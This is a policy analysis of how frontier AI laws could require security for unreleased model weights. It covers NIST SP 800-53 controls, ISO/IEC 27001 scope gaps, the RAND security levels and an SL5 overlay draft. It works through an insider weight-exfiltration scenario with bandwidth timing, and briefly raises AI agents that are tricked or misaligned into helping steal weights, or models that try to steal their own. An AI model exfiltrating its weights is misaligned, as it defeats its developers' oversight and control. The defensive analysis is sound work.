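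An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is weak evidence that a particular attacker would fail. Auditors do not have to try to break in. A company could identify theft by a foreign intelligence service as a risk, conclude that it could not afford to prevent the theft, have the responsible manager accept the remaining risk, and still keep its certificate. The auditors might question how the company reached that conclusion, but the standard sets no limit on how much risk of losing model weights a company may accept.

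### A valid certificate that leaves out the training cluster

Suppose a developer sells access to its models through a website and an interface for business customers. The customers want to know that their data is safe, so the developer obtains an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with this invented scope: "The development, operation and support of the company's chat and business services, from its San Francisco office." The developer trains its next model on a cluster of several thousand chips in a rented data centre in another state. The research team runs the cluster with its own accounts and administrators.

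The cluster holds the company's most valuable file but is outside the certificate's scope. The auditors check how the company handles customer data, find everything in order and renew the certificate. The process involves no dishonesty, and it gives customers what they asked for.

The standard offers some protection against this. When a company sets its scope, it has to consider how activities inside the scope depend on those outside it. Because finished models pass from the cluster to the chat service, an auditor could ask how the company controls that transfer. However, the company could answer by showing that it checks each model on arrival, which helps protect the chat service but does nothing to prevent theft from the cluster.

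A law could close this gap by specifying the scope of certification, for example by requiring it to cover every system that stores or runs unreleased weights. It could also require the developer to give the regulator its scope statement and statement of applicability. Without these documents, the regulator can learn very little about the security of the weights from an ISO/IEC 27001 certification.

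### An insider copies a weight file

Suppose a researcher working on an unreleased model has an account that can read its weights, a 1-terabyte file on the training cluster. One evening the researcher copies the file to another machine on the company's network and starts sending it to a rented server outside. The researcher doesn't need to hack anything, because the company has already granted access.

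Under AC-3, the most basic access control in SP 800-53, the system confirms that the researcher has permission and allows the copy. Other controls could interfere with the theft, and the table lists the most relevant ones with the lowest NIST baseline that includes each.

| Control | Lowest baseline | How it could help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Moderate | Limits accounts to what each job requires | Whose job requires the raw weights |
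| SC-28(1), encryption of stored data | Moderate | Makes a stolen disk useless | The researcher's account can decrypt the file |
| SC-7(5), blocking network traffic by default | Moderate | Stops uploads to unapproved places | Which places the company approves |
| SI-4(4), monitoring traffic in and out | Moderate | Could reveal a large upload | What counts as unusual traffic |
| AC-2(12), monitoring accounts for atypical use | High | Could reveal the copying | What counts as atypical, and who gets the alert |
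| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | None | Stops the researcher from acting alone | Which actions need two people |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | None | Directly requires the company to stop data from leaking out | How to do it, and how often to test it |
| SI-4(18), analysing traffic for covert exfiltration | None | Could reveal an upload disguised as normal traffic | Where inside the network to look |
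| PM-12, insider threat programme | Outside the baselines | Combines warning signs from different departments | Which signs to collect |

The controls that best fit weight theft are not in the high baseline. A developer could implement all 370 of its controls without requiring a second person to approve copying the weights and without testing whether anyone could smuggle a file out.

This is deliberate. NIST lists insider threats among the conditions that the baselines do not address, and advises organisations that face them to add controls from the rest of the catalogue. A developer that applied only the high baseline would therefore not be following NIST's advice, but it would probably comply with a law that required only that baseline. The baselines do include a few measures against insiders, such as training staff to recognise them and disabling the accounts of people who pose a significant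 risk, but these help only if someone already suspects the researcher.

The blanks matter almost as much as the choice of controls. Two hypothetical developers could both apply the high baseline but fill in the blanks in AC-2(12) differently. One defines atypical use to include any person's account reading more than 1% of a weight file, and sends the alert to a team on duty all night. The other looks for logins from unfamiliar countries and puts the results in a weekly report. Probably only the first would catch the researcher, but an auditor could find both in full compliance with the control.

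ISO/IEC 27001 might do better or worse than the high baseline, depending on how honestly the company assesses its risks. The certificate has no bearing on the theft if the cluster is out of scope. If the cluster is in scope, a serious assessment should rank insider theft near the top, and the company would have to decide how to address it. It might then require dual authorisation, which the high baseline does not.

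Annex A has controls on separating conflicting duties, restricting privileged access, keeping logs and monitoring systems for anomalies. The 2022 edition added a control on preventing data leakage, which requires measures on systems that handle sensitive information but does not specify which ones. A company that put modest filtering on its email and network could claim to have implemented the control.

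### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of a weight file offers a defence that most secrets lack. A spy can memorise a formula or photograph a page, but 1 terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and all of them have to leave the building somehow. If the company limits how fast data can flow out of the cluster, the theft takes a predictable amount of time:

- At 10 gigabits per second, a speed that data centres easily exceed, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
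- At 100 megabits per second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The stricter limits give the company more time to notice a theft. A researcher could complete a 13-minute upload outside working hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same upload would take three months and would have to continue through working days, log reviews and software updates. The delay helps only if someone is monitoring uploads, and a company that deleted its logs every week might never learn how much data had left in total.

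These figures are also somewhat optimistic. A thief can shrink the file considerably by storing each number less precisely, which makes the model slightly worse. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 would reduce 93 days to about 23. The limit also has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined, because 100 connections of 1 megabit per second are as fast as one connection of 100 megabits per second. The company would have to block portable drives separately, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

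How strict the limit can be depends on what the cluster is for. A public chat service that produced a million words per second, at about six bytes per word, would send out 48 megabits of text per second. A limit that allowed this would let the whole weight file out in about two days. An unreleased model has far fewer users. If 500 employees were each reading ten words per second, the model would need to send out only about a quarter of a megabit per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second is therefore conceivable for the unreleased weights that California and Illinois mention. Researchers would dislike it because they often need to move logs, datasets and other models, and they would need a separate, guarded route for large transfers.

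Neither SP 800-53 nor ISO/IEC 27001 sets such a number. SC-7(10) requires the organisation to prevent exfiltration, and NIST suggests comparing traffic with the volume expected, but the control contains no limit and no blank for the organisation to fill in with one. Two other enhancements come closer. AU-5(3) slows or rejects network traffic above a threshold, but only to stop activity logs from running out of space. SC-31(2) has a blank for a maximum speed, but only for covert channels, which are hidden ways of signalling through a system. No baseline includes any of these three enhancements. In ISO/IEC 27001, the control on data leakage leaves the choice of measures to the company.

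A legislature or regulator that wanted to limit how fast data can leave would have to write the limit itself. A fixed speed would suit some models and not others, because smaller files take less time to copy out. At 1 megabit per second, a 100-gigabyte file would leave in about nine days. A better rule might set a minimum time for copying out the full weights, such as 60 days, and let each developer work out the speed. An inspector could check compliance fairly easily by trying to send out a large dummy file.

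### State attackers and SP 800-172

The baselines also do not address what NIST calls advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. Most of them work for governments, so even the high baseline is not designed to stop the intelligence services at the top of RAND's scale. ISO/IEC 27001 does not specify an attacker.

NIST wrote a different document, SP 800-172, for this problem. It supplements SP 800-171, a standard for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The 2021 edition adds 35 requirements for protecting especially important information against advanced attackers, including dual authorisation for sensitive operations, isolating parts of the network, hunting for intruders and planting false information to mislead them. Ee and colleagues' 2023 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,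 a think tank, has an appendix on SP 800-172 as a form of layered defence.

SP 800-172 fits weight theft better than the high baseline does, but a law would have to do more than name it. It assumes that the company already meets SP 800-171, so the law would have to require both. NIST also did not expect every requirement in SP 800-172 to apply everywhere, and left federal agencies to choose among them when they write contracts. A frontier AI law would need someone to make that choice and to fill in the blanks, which SP 800-172 also has.

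SP 800-172 assumes that a highly skilled attacker may get in, and many of its requirements are meant to limit the damage and keep the organisation working. This makes sense for a weapons manufacturer that can contain an intruder before losing all of its designs. Containment helps an AI developer less once a complete weight file has been stolen, because the developer cannot recall the copy. For weights, most of the benefit comes from catching the intruder before the transfer finishes.

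### Accelerators, copies in use and AI agents

To run a model, a developer has to load its weights, usually in decrypted form, into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. The encryption required by SC-28(1) protects stored data, but not weights that have been loaded this way. Some recent accelerators can protect data while processing it, but none of NIST's baselines includes the closest controls in the catalogue, such as SC-51 on hardware-based protection.

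NIST wrote the SP 800-53 catalogue for all types of computing platform, including supercomputers, and its high baseline covers tampering with equipment and counterfeit parts. But the controls are general, so a developer has to work out for itself whether "tamper resistance" extends to the maintenance ports on an accelerator, and an auditor who knows ordinary servers may not think to ask.

Weights are also harder to isolate than many other secrets. A company can keep a master copy of a film or a chemical formula offline until someone needs it, but a popular model has to run continuously on many servers, often in several data centres. Dual authorisation works well when a person wants to copy the weights, but two employees cannot approve every server restart. The company has to distinguish between people who read the weights and machines that load them, and neither standard makes that distinction.

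NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) explicitly mentions model weights, recommending that secure code storage include those that need protection. But the guidance covers how companies develop a model, not how they deploy and operate it, so it does not apply to the servers that run the model for customers. NIST also describes it as "not a checklist", which would make it as awkward to name in a law as SP 800-53.

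It does partly fill a gap that Ee and colleagues identified in 2023. They found no catalogue for AI comparable to SP 800-53 and urged NIST or an industry body to write one. NIST has since begun work on overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI systems.

Developers now let AI agents write code, run experiments and operate other software inside their networks, sometimes with access to weights. An agent could help steal the weights if an attacker tricked it or if its training had gone wrong. The access controls in SP 800-53 apply to agents because NIST requires authorization for processes acting on a user's behalf. Under AC-6, a company can limit an agent's account to the access its task requires, as it would for a temporary worker.

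Other controls are designed for people. A company cannot run a background check on a model or deter it with the threat of dismissal. Monitoring for atypical use is also harder. NIST's examples are access at unusual times of day and from unusual places, but an agent may work all night on dozens of machines at once, and its pattern of use may change with each new task. A limit on outbound data, by contrast, works the same way whether a person or a program sends the file.

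### The case for ordinary security

Defenders of these standards can reply that thieves rarely need sophisticated methods. If an attacker can get in with a stolen password or through outdated software, protections inside the accelerators are irrelevant. SP 800-53 covers these weaknesses thoroughly. Even its low baseline requires staff to log in with more than a password and the organisation to scan for known vulnerabilities and fix them.

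The few public cases, including the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted, partly support this reply. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy.

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about AI chips and data centres, used equally simple methods. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Although this method would not work for a terabyte of weights, it required no hacking skill.

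These people were employees and partners with permission to see what they took, not state hackers breaking through advanced defences or strangers guessing passwords. The baselines leave this kind of threat to additional controls. The catalogue has an enhancement for the situation that Meta and Mistral faced, AC-3(9), under which an organisation releases information only to systems with specified protections, but none of the baselines includes it. The cases are therefore better evidence for the full catalogue than for the high baseline.

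Known leaks are also a biased sample. A leak that ends up on a public website is easy to count, while an intelligence service that steals weights has good reason to hide the theft. The small number of known leaks therefore doesn't show that states are not trying to steal weights, or that ordinary precautions would stop them.

Ordinary precautions still make a state's work harder, because a government hacker will also use an old vulnerability if one is available. That is a good reason to require the high baseline as a minimum. But large developers probably already do much of what it requires, since some of them cite SP 800-53 in their own frameworks. If so, a law that required only the baseline would mostly make existing practice mandatory. It would be more likely to change how developers protect their weights if it also required dual authorisation for copying them, regular exfiltration tests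 and a limit on outbound data.

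## Security levels written for model weights

SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 cover all kinds of information, so a law that references either one still has to specify which controls matter for model weights. RAND made that selection in the five security levels it published in 2024, SL1 to SL5, by working out what it would take to stop each grade of attacker.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND asked experts how likely each of its five grades of attacker would be to succeed by each of 38 routes to the weights, in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. It summarised the answers as scores from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). RAND then placed defences against each route at the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker grades and higher for state attackers, so a company needs defences against them only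 at SL4 or SL5. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation, so the levels depend more on expert judgement than on a formula.

The routes fall into nine categories, four of which cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code or stealing passwords. The other five are eavesdropping, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, attacks specific to AI, and human intelligence, which includes extortion and planting job candidates. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician, and RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

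| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers running untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider threat programme |
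| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on the rate of output, isolated storage, chips that protect weights in use |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

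Whether a law covers insiders depends on the security level it requires. SL2 does not cover them, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer at SL2 would have no particular defence against the researcher in the earlier example who copies a weight file to a rented server.

The upper levels are less well supported. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The second view is more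 persuasive for public models than for unreleased ones.

A law that named one of these levels would also bring in other documents. SL3 calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, SL4 for compliance with FedRAMP's high standard, and SL5 for protection equivalent to that of top secret intelligence material.

### A level as a goal and as a checklist

Each RAND level has two parts. The definition is a goal, because it identifies an attacker that the system should stop. The benchmark is a checklist of the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for reaching that goal. A law that required "SL3" without saying more would leave open which of the two it meant. The clauses below, both invented, would settle the matter in opposite ways:

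- "A developer shall protect unreleased model weights so that a criminal syndicate or an insider would be unlikely to steal them."
- "A developer shall implement every measure in RAND's benchmarks for SL1, SL2 and SL3."

An auditor can check most of the second clause by looking, for example at whether staff log in with hardware security keys and whether the company keeps a risk register. A few items are vaguer, such as the "general increased capacity" that SL3 requires of the security team, but the auditor can at least go through them one at a time.

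To check the first clause, the auditor has to predict what would happen in an attack. The obvious method is to hire people to try to steal the weights. One success would reveal a weakness but would not prove that theft was likely, and a few failures would be only limited evidence that it was unlikely. Suppose the law counted theft as unlikely when no more than one attempt in ten would succeed. A company with a true rate of one in five would still withstand ten independent attempts about 11% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in ten, the auditor would need 29 failures in a row. The attempts would also have to be independent, which they are not if the same team makes all of them, and the company would have to leave its systems unchanged throughout.

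Even a company that met the goal could eventually have its weights stolen. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts would give the thieves a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. After a theft, a court would therefore have to decide whether the company had been careless or unlucky. It would probably do so by asking which protections the company had in place. The goal would then become a checklist anyway, and the company would learn what was on it only after the theft.

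The checklist's weakness is that it can miss the actual route of attack. A company might implement every item on its own network and then give a copy of the weights to a customer with poor security, much as Mistral did. The goal covers that mistake. A legislature could use both, with the checklist as a minimum and the goal as a general duty for whatever the list leaves out. The regulator would then need to argue about probabilities only when a company had met the list but still looked unsafe.

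### The SL5 Standard for AI Security

RAND's SL5 benchmark adds fewer than twenty short items to the lower levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn SL5 into a technical standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published as a preliminary draft (version 0.1) in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as a project inside a nonprofit. Security staff from frontier developers took part, and the acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with a note that this does not imply endorsement.

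SL5 is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. No auditor could hire a team like that to test compliance, so a law requiring SL5 would have to rely on a checklist.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and staff vetting.

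The overlay adjusts existing controls in NIST SP 800-53 for one kind of system. For each control, it reprints NIST's text, fills in some of the blanks ("parameter values") and adds explanation ("supplemental guidance"). It covers 43 controls, including enhancements, in 10 families. Among them are dual authorisation, exfiltration prevention and an insider threat programme, so the overlay is much better suited to preventing weight theft than NIST's high baseline is.

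Its central idea is the Weight Enclave, a closed area for the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model. The enclaves sit inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run there. Researchers, and AI models working for them, run experiments elsewhere on the closed network without direct access to the weights.

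The researcher who tried to copy a weight file would run into several of these barriers:

1. The enclave would refuse to run a copying script, because nobody had tested and signed it.
2. An authorised transfer of the weights would need a second person's approval, if the developer had included such transfers in its dual authorisation rules.
3. If the researcher got past both, the limit on outgoing data would slow the copy down.
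4. A copy that reached the larger network would still have no connection to a rented server outside.

The drawback is that the network cannot contain any systems open to the public. A company could use it to develop a model and run it internally, but could not sell access to the model from it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and gets more value from using its best model than from selling it. A law that applied the draft to every frontier model would come close to banning commercial chat services. Training across several sites might also become impractical, because data above the enclave's transfer limit has to be moved on encrypted physical media.

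A developer could implement all 43 controls and still fall well short of SL5. The draft leaves out most of the ordinary controls in existing high-security baselines, though Thiergart and colleagues consider those controls necessary too. Later versions are to build on Impact Level 6, a set of US Defense Department requirements, but the first version does not map its controls to it. The first version also has no measures specific to AI models that try to steal their own weights, and it gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data.

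Ten of the draft's 43 controls mostly refer to NIST's guide to supply chain security, SP 800-161, and the draft's rules on vetting staff rely on a separate framework by the task force. A legislature that cited the draft in a law would need to read both documents as well.

### Two controls read as law

SC-7(10) is the most important control against weight theft. NIST's requirement, which the overlay leaves unchanged, begins "Prevent the exfiltration of information". Under the supplemental guidance, developers should physically limit the rate of outgoing data "to make weight exfiltration infeasible within acceptable time scales".

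This is sensible engineering advice but would make a poor law, because the developer decides what is acceptable. One developer might set a limit that would make a theft take three months, and another might set one that would allow it in a day. An inspector could measure both limits but would have no basis for calling the second a violation. The overlay also leaves blank how often the developer must test its defences against exfiltration.

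The data limit appears only in the overlay's guidance. Guidance normally explains how to carry out a control, while a parameter value completes the control itself. A developer could therefore argue that the law required it to prevent exfiltration but only advised it to install a limit. A statute that named the overlay would have to specify whether the guidance was binding.

SC-29 comes much closer to legal precision. It requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for components of its choice, and the overlay specifies "at least two encryptors from different suppliers per inter-facility connection". Encryptors scramble data travelling between buildings, and using two suppliers is meant to prevent a flaw in one device from exposing the data. An inspector can follow the cable, count the devices and read the labels. Compliance could still be disputed if, for example, two manufacturers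 used the same chip, but most cases would be clear.

SC-29 also protects much less. It secures the link between two sites and would do nothing about an insider at either end. A legislature that kept only the precise controls would lose the one that most directly limits theft, so it would do better to replace SC-7(10) with the minimum copying time suggested earlier. An invented clause could read:

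- "The combined rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave shall be low enough that copying the smallest complete set of protected weights in it would take at least 60 days."

The regulator would still have to decide whether "smallest" meant the file as stored or the file after a thief had compressed it. Thiergart and colleagues list the right limit as an open question, so a later version may include a number.

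### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is writing overlays of its own. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, lists five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chat assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

Only the last is specifically for companies that build models. The page gives weights as an example of the components the overlays will address, but most organisations with a chat assistant or a forecasting tool are protecting something far less valuable than a frontier developer's weights.

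The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline of the overlay on predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued in January for a workshop. Its examples are software that predicts when machines will need maintenance and software that screens job applicants. The outline assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline of SP 800-53B, which is reasonable for a maintenance forecast but too low a starting point for frontier weights. NIST planned to include this assumption in the overview volume for the whole series, so it could also apply to the developers' overlay, but NIST said it would revisit the point after feedback.

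The outline includes SC-7(10) but proposes to adapt only the control's discussion, leaving the requirement and its blank unchanged. If NIST did the same in the developers' overlay, a law that named the overlay would have the same problem with SC-7(10) as a law that named the SL5 draft.

A legislature cannot yet incorporate the developers' overlay, because NIST has not published it. In January, NIST planned to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The developers' overlay, planned as NISTIR 8605C, comes later in the series. On 20 October 2026, the project page still had only an August 2025 concept paper and the January outline.

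On that day NIST also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 under which federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not alter documents it had already issued.

The new name doesn't change the controls, but it could confuse readers of a statute. NIST's "super intelligence systems" include software that sorts job applications, while an ordinary reader might think of a machine smarter than any human. SP 800-53 also already uses "SI" as the code for its System and Information Integrity family of controls. A drafter could avoid most of this confusion by citing a document's number instead of the project's name.

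### What developers say about their own security

Google uses RAND's scale most directly. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which means RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This falls between SL2 and SL3.

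According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the previous version recommended SL2 for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks, and SL3 for models that had substantially accelerated AI research. It recommended SL4 for a model able to replace any of Google's own teams working on AI capabilities, but added that the whole field would have to adopt that level. These recommendations are targets based on what a model can do, and they don't show that Google's systems have reached those levels.

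Other developers mostly describe their security without RAND's labels. The table uses METR's December 2025 comparison and sets each developer's wording beside RAND's definitions.

| Developer | What its policy described | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under its ASL-3 standard | Strong protection against criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programmes | SL3 |
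| Microsoft, for high-risk models | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | SL3 |
| xAI | Protection against theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | SL3, if that includes insiders |
| OpenAI, for models with "High" capability | A list of practices, such as access management and auditing | Unclear, because it specifies no attacker |
| Amazon | A list of tools, such as encryption and hardware login tokens | Unclear, for the same reason |

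xAI wrote that it had already implemented its protection. Anthropic and Microsoft described what they would require once a model became dangerous enough, so their entries do not show what was in place on a given day. None of the five policies claimed protection against a state's top-priority operations, and the Institute for Security and Technology states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5.

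The same level number can also mean different things in different frameworks. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has its own four security levels. Its level 3 is meant to withstand concerted attempts supported by a state, while RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand criminals and insiders. A statute that required "security level 3" without naming a source could therefore be read as requiring either one.

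### Whether a law should name a level

The levels fit the problem, because RAND and the SL5 Task Force chose their measures with weight theft in mind. They also let a law ask for more security as models become more dangerous. A computing threshold such as 10^26 operations treats every model above the line alike, whereas a legislature that used levels could write, for example:

- "A developer shall protect at SL3 or higher any unreleased model that could give a person with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon."

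This would depend on tests of what models can do, but many developers already run them. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared. However, a developer would save money by finding its model less capable, so someone outside the company would need to check the tests as well as the security.

The levels cover only model weights, which are part of what a thief might want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes to the research ideas behind a model and proposed a separate set of five levels for them. A competitor with enough computing power might prefer those ideas to the weights. This limits what a law on weight security can achieve, though the weights are still worth protecting.

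A more serious objection is that nobody has a formal duty to maintain the levels. RAND published its report as research, and the SL5 Task Force is a project that could lose its funding. If a measure turned out to be useless, developers might have to keep paying for it until the legislature acted. Supporters of the levels can point out that NIST lets anyone write an overlay, as the online talk *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains, but this permission doesn't provide funding to keep an overlay up to date. It would be safer for a public agency to take over the text, correct it and publish it under its own name.

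Some of the controls are also unproven. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to screen incoming data for content designed to sabotage AI systems, but acknowledge that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. They also find that current AI chips lack some of the protections SL5 needs, so developers can't currently buy chips that meet it.

This objection is strong against making SL5 compulsory now but much weaker against SL3, where RAND's experts disagreed mainly about details. A law could require SL3 today and, for SL5, only the early steps, such as asking chip makers for the missing features. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, staffing and buildings, so that developers could adopt SL5 if it became strategically important. That seems more realistic than ordering companies to reach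 SL5 alone.

The cost is hard to judge. RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, and Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their controls. The closed network, the escorts and the ban on interactive coding inside enclaves would slow research, which may matter more to a developer than the cost of construction. A legislature could limit these burdens by reserving the upper levels for the few models whose theft would be most dangerous.

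Staff vetting also raises legal difficulties. The SL5 draft calls for detailed background disclosures and intensive monitoring of the people closest to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws. Both states have frontier AI laws, and either might have to amend its privacy laws before it could require SL5. Companies also lack the government's powers to investigate job applicants, and the draft suggests that adequate vetting may require new statutory authority.

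Finally, these levels have no established profession of accredited assessors. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. A regulator should probably assume it does not, since the approver works for the company that would have to pay for any repairs.

An overlay is easier to audit against than RAND's own lists, which have no testing procedures. Pillitteri and Vassilev note that assessors can use NIST's existing procedures for testing SP 800-53 controls, set out in SP 800-53A, and many security auditors already know them. But the task force has written its overlay for SL5, the hardest level to achieve, while SL3, the more plausible legal minimum, still exists mainly as a list in a research report. A legislature that wanted to require SL3 would first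 need someone to write it out as controls that an auditor could test.

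## Fixed editions and automatic updates

Suppose a frontier AI law requires developers to apply the high baseline of SP 800-53B, and NIST publishes a new edition that adds ten controls to that baseline. Developers' obligations the next day depend on whether the law's reference is static or dynamic.

With a static reference, the developer must keep applying the old edition, and the ten new controls are optional. With a dynamic reference, it must implement all ten. Unless the law allows time to prepare, the developer is in violation on Tuesday morning, even though some of the controls might take a year to build.

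The two kinds of reference also differ in who decides which controls the law requires. Legislators can read every control in a dated edition before they vote, but if they adopt future editions, they leave the choice of controls to NIST's staff. Those staff write mainly for federal agencies and may not have considered AI developers at all. Critics also object that a legislature may not constitutionally delegate that much power.

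### Why federal agencies must name an edition

US federal agencies have to use static references. Under 1 CFR 51.1(f), a rule of the Office of the Federal Register, an agency's regulation incorporates only the edition the office's director has approved, and "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The regulation must give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. To adopt a new edition, the agency has to publish a notice, amend its regulation and file a copy of the new text with the office.

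This rule would apply to the FRONTIER Act's minimum security requirements, because the Under Secretary of Commerce would issue them as regulations. If the requirements cited SP 800-53, they would have to specify one edition. The annual review that the bill requires would be the natural time to consider a newer edition.

Part 51 could also make it harder for the Under Secretary to incorporate NIST's controls, because the director assumes that an agency should not incorporate its own publications, except in unusual cases. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so the director would have to decide whether NIST and the Under Secretary counted as the same agency. If they did, the Under Secretary could still copy the controls into the regulation, since NIST claims no copyright in them in the United States.

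The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012), from a federal body that studies how agencies work, notes that updating a regulation to cite a new edition of a standard can be slow because it can require a full round of rulemaking with public comment. Some agencies avoid this by not penalising companies that follow a newer edition the agency considers at least as good as the old one. This helps developers that want to do more than the law requires, but it doesn't compel reluctant ones to follow the newer edition.

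The edition rule does not bind Congress or state legislatures. It is a regulation based on a statute about what federal agencies must publish in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of regulations. Under that statute, a document incorporated by reference counts as published there if the Register's director approves the reference. An act of Congress needs no such approval, and a regulation could not limit what Congress may enact.

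Congress used this freedom in the U.S. Code's *Mandatory toy safety standards*, which made a toy safety standard by the private body ASTM International compulsory "as it exists on August 14, 2008" and provided for automatic updates. ASTM must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission of each revision. The revision becomes binding 180 days later unless the Commission determines, within the first 90 days, that it does not improve safety. A similar provision elsewhere in the U.S. Code lets the Commission choose a later starting date.

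### Nevada and Ohio

A 2009 Nevada law goes further. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Security and Privacy of Personal Information* requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the "current version" of the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard. The PCI Security Standards Council, a private body founded by the card companies, writes the standard. When the council publishes a new version, these businesses' legal duties change without approval from any Nevada official.

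The restaurant doesn't have to comply with a new version immediately, because the statute gives it until the compliance date set in the standard or by the council. The council therefore decides both what the law requires and when. It published version 4.0 in March 2022, let companies keep using the previous version until March 2024 and postponed many of the new requirements until March 2025. It could have given Nevada's businesses only one month.

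Lawyers complained about this arrangement from the start. InfoLawGroup's *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009) called the standard's constant revision one of the biggest problems with the duty. Fox Rothschild's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard Comes to Nevada* (2009) objected that the compliance deadlines came from the card issuers rather than the standard. The current statute does not mention issuers' deadlines, so if only the issuers had set one, it would be unclear when the legal duty began.

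In Nevada, a business that complies is not liable for damages from a data breach unless its own gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. A business that misses the deadline for a new version therefore breaks the law and loses this protection.

Ohio uses a dynamic reference in a safe harbour. The Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354* gives a business a defence against lawsuits claiming that its poor security led to a breach of personal information. To qualify, its security programme must reasonably conform to the current version of a listed framework. The code's *Reasonable conformance* lists frameworks including SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The business has one year to conform to a final revision of a framework, counted from the publication date stated in the revision.

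When a new edition comes out, an Ohio business has no new duty and keeps its safe harbour defence under the old edition for another year. If it never updates its programme, it does not break this law, but after that year it can no longer use the defence in court.

A business that combines frameworks can get more than a year to adopt a new edition. Suppose it relies on SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, and a new edition of the first appears on 1 March 2027 and of the second on 1 December 2027. Ohio counts the year from the later date, so the business has until 1 December 2028 to conform to both, which gives it 21 months to adopt the new SP 800-53.

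The Ohio law also shows how a reference can change without anyone intending it. The law lists SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls, and SP 800-53A, which contains the testing procedures. When Ohio passed the law in 2018, SP 800-53 still included baselines, which are sets of controls that make a sensible starting point for a business. NIST later moved the baselines to SP 800-53B, which is not on Ohio's list, so the listed catalogue no longer includes them even though the legislature changed nothing.

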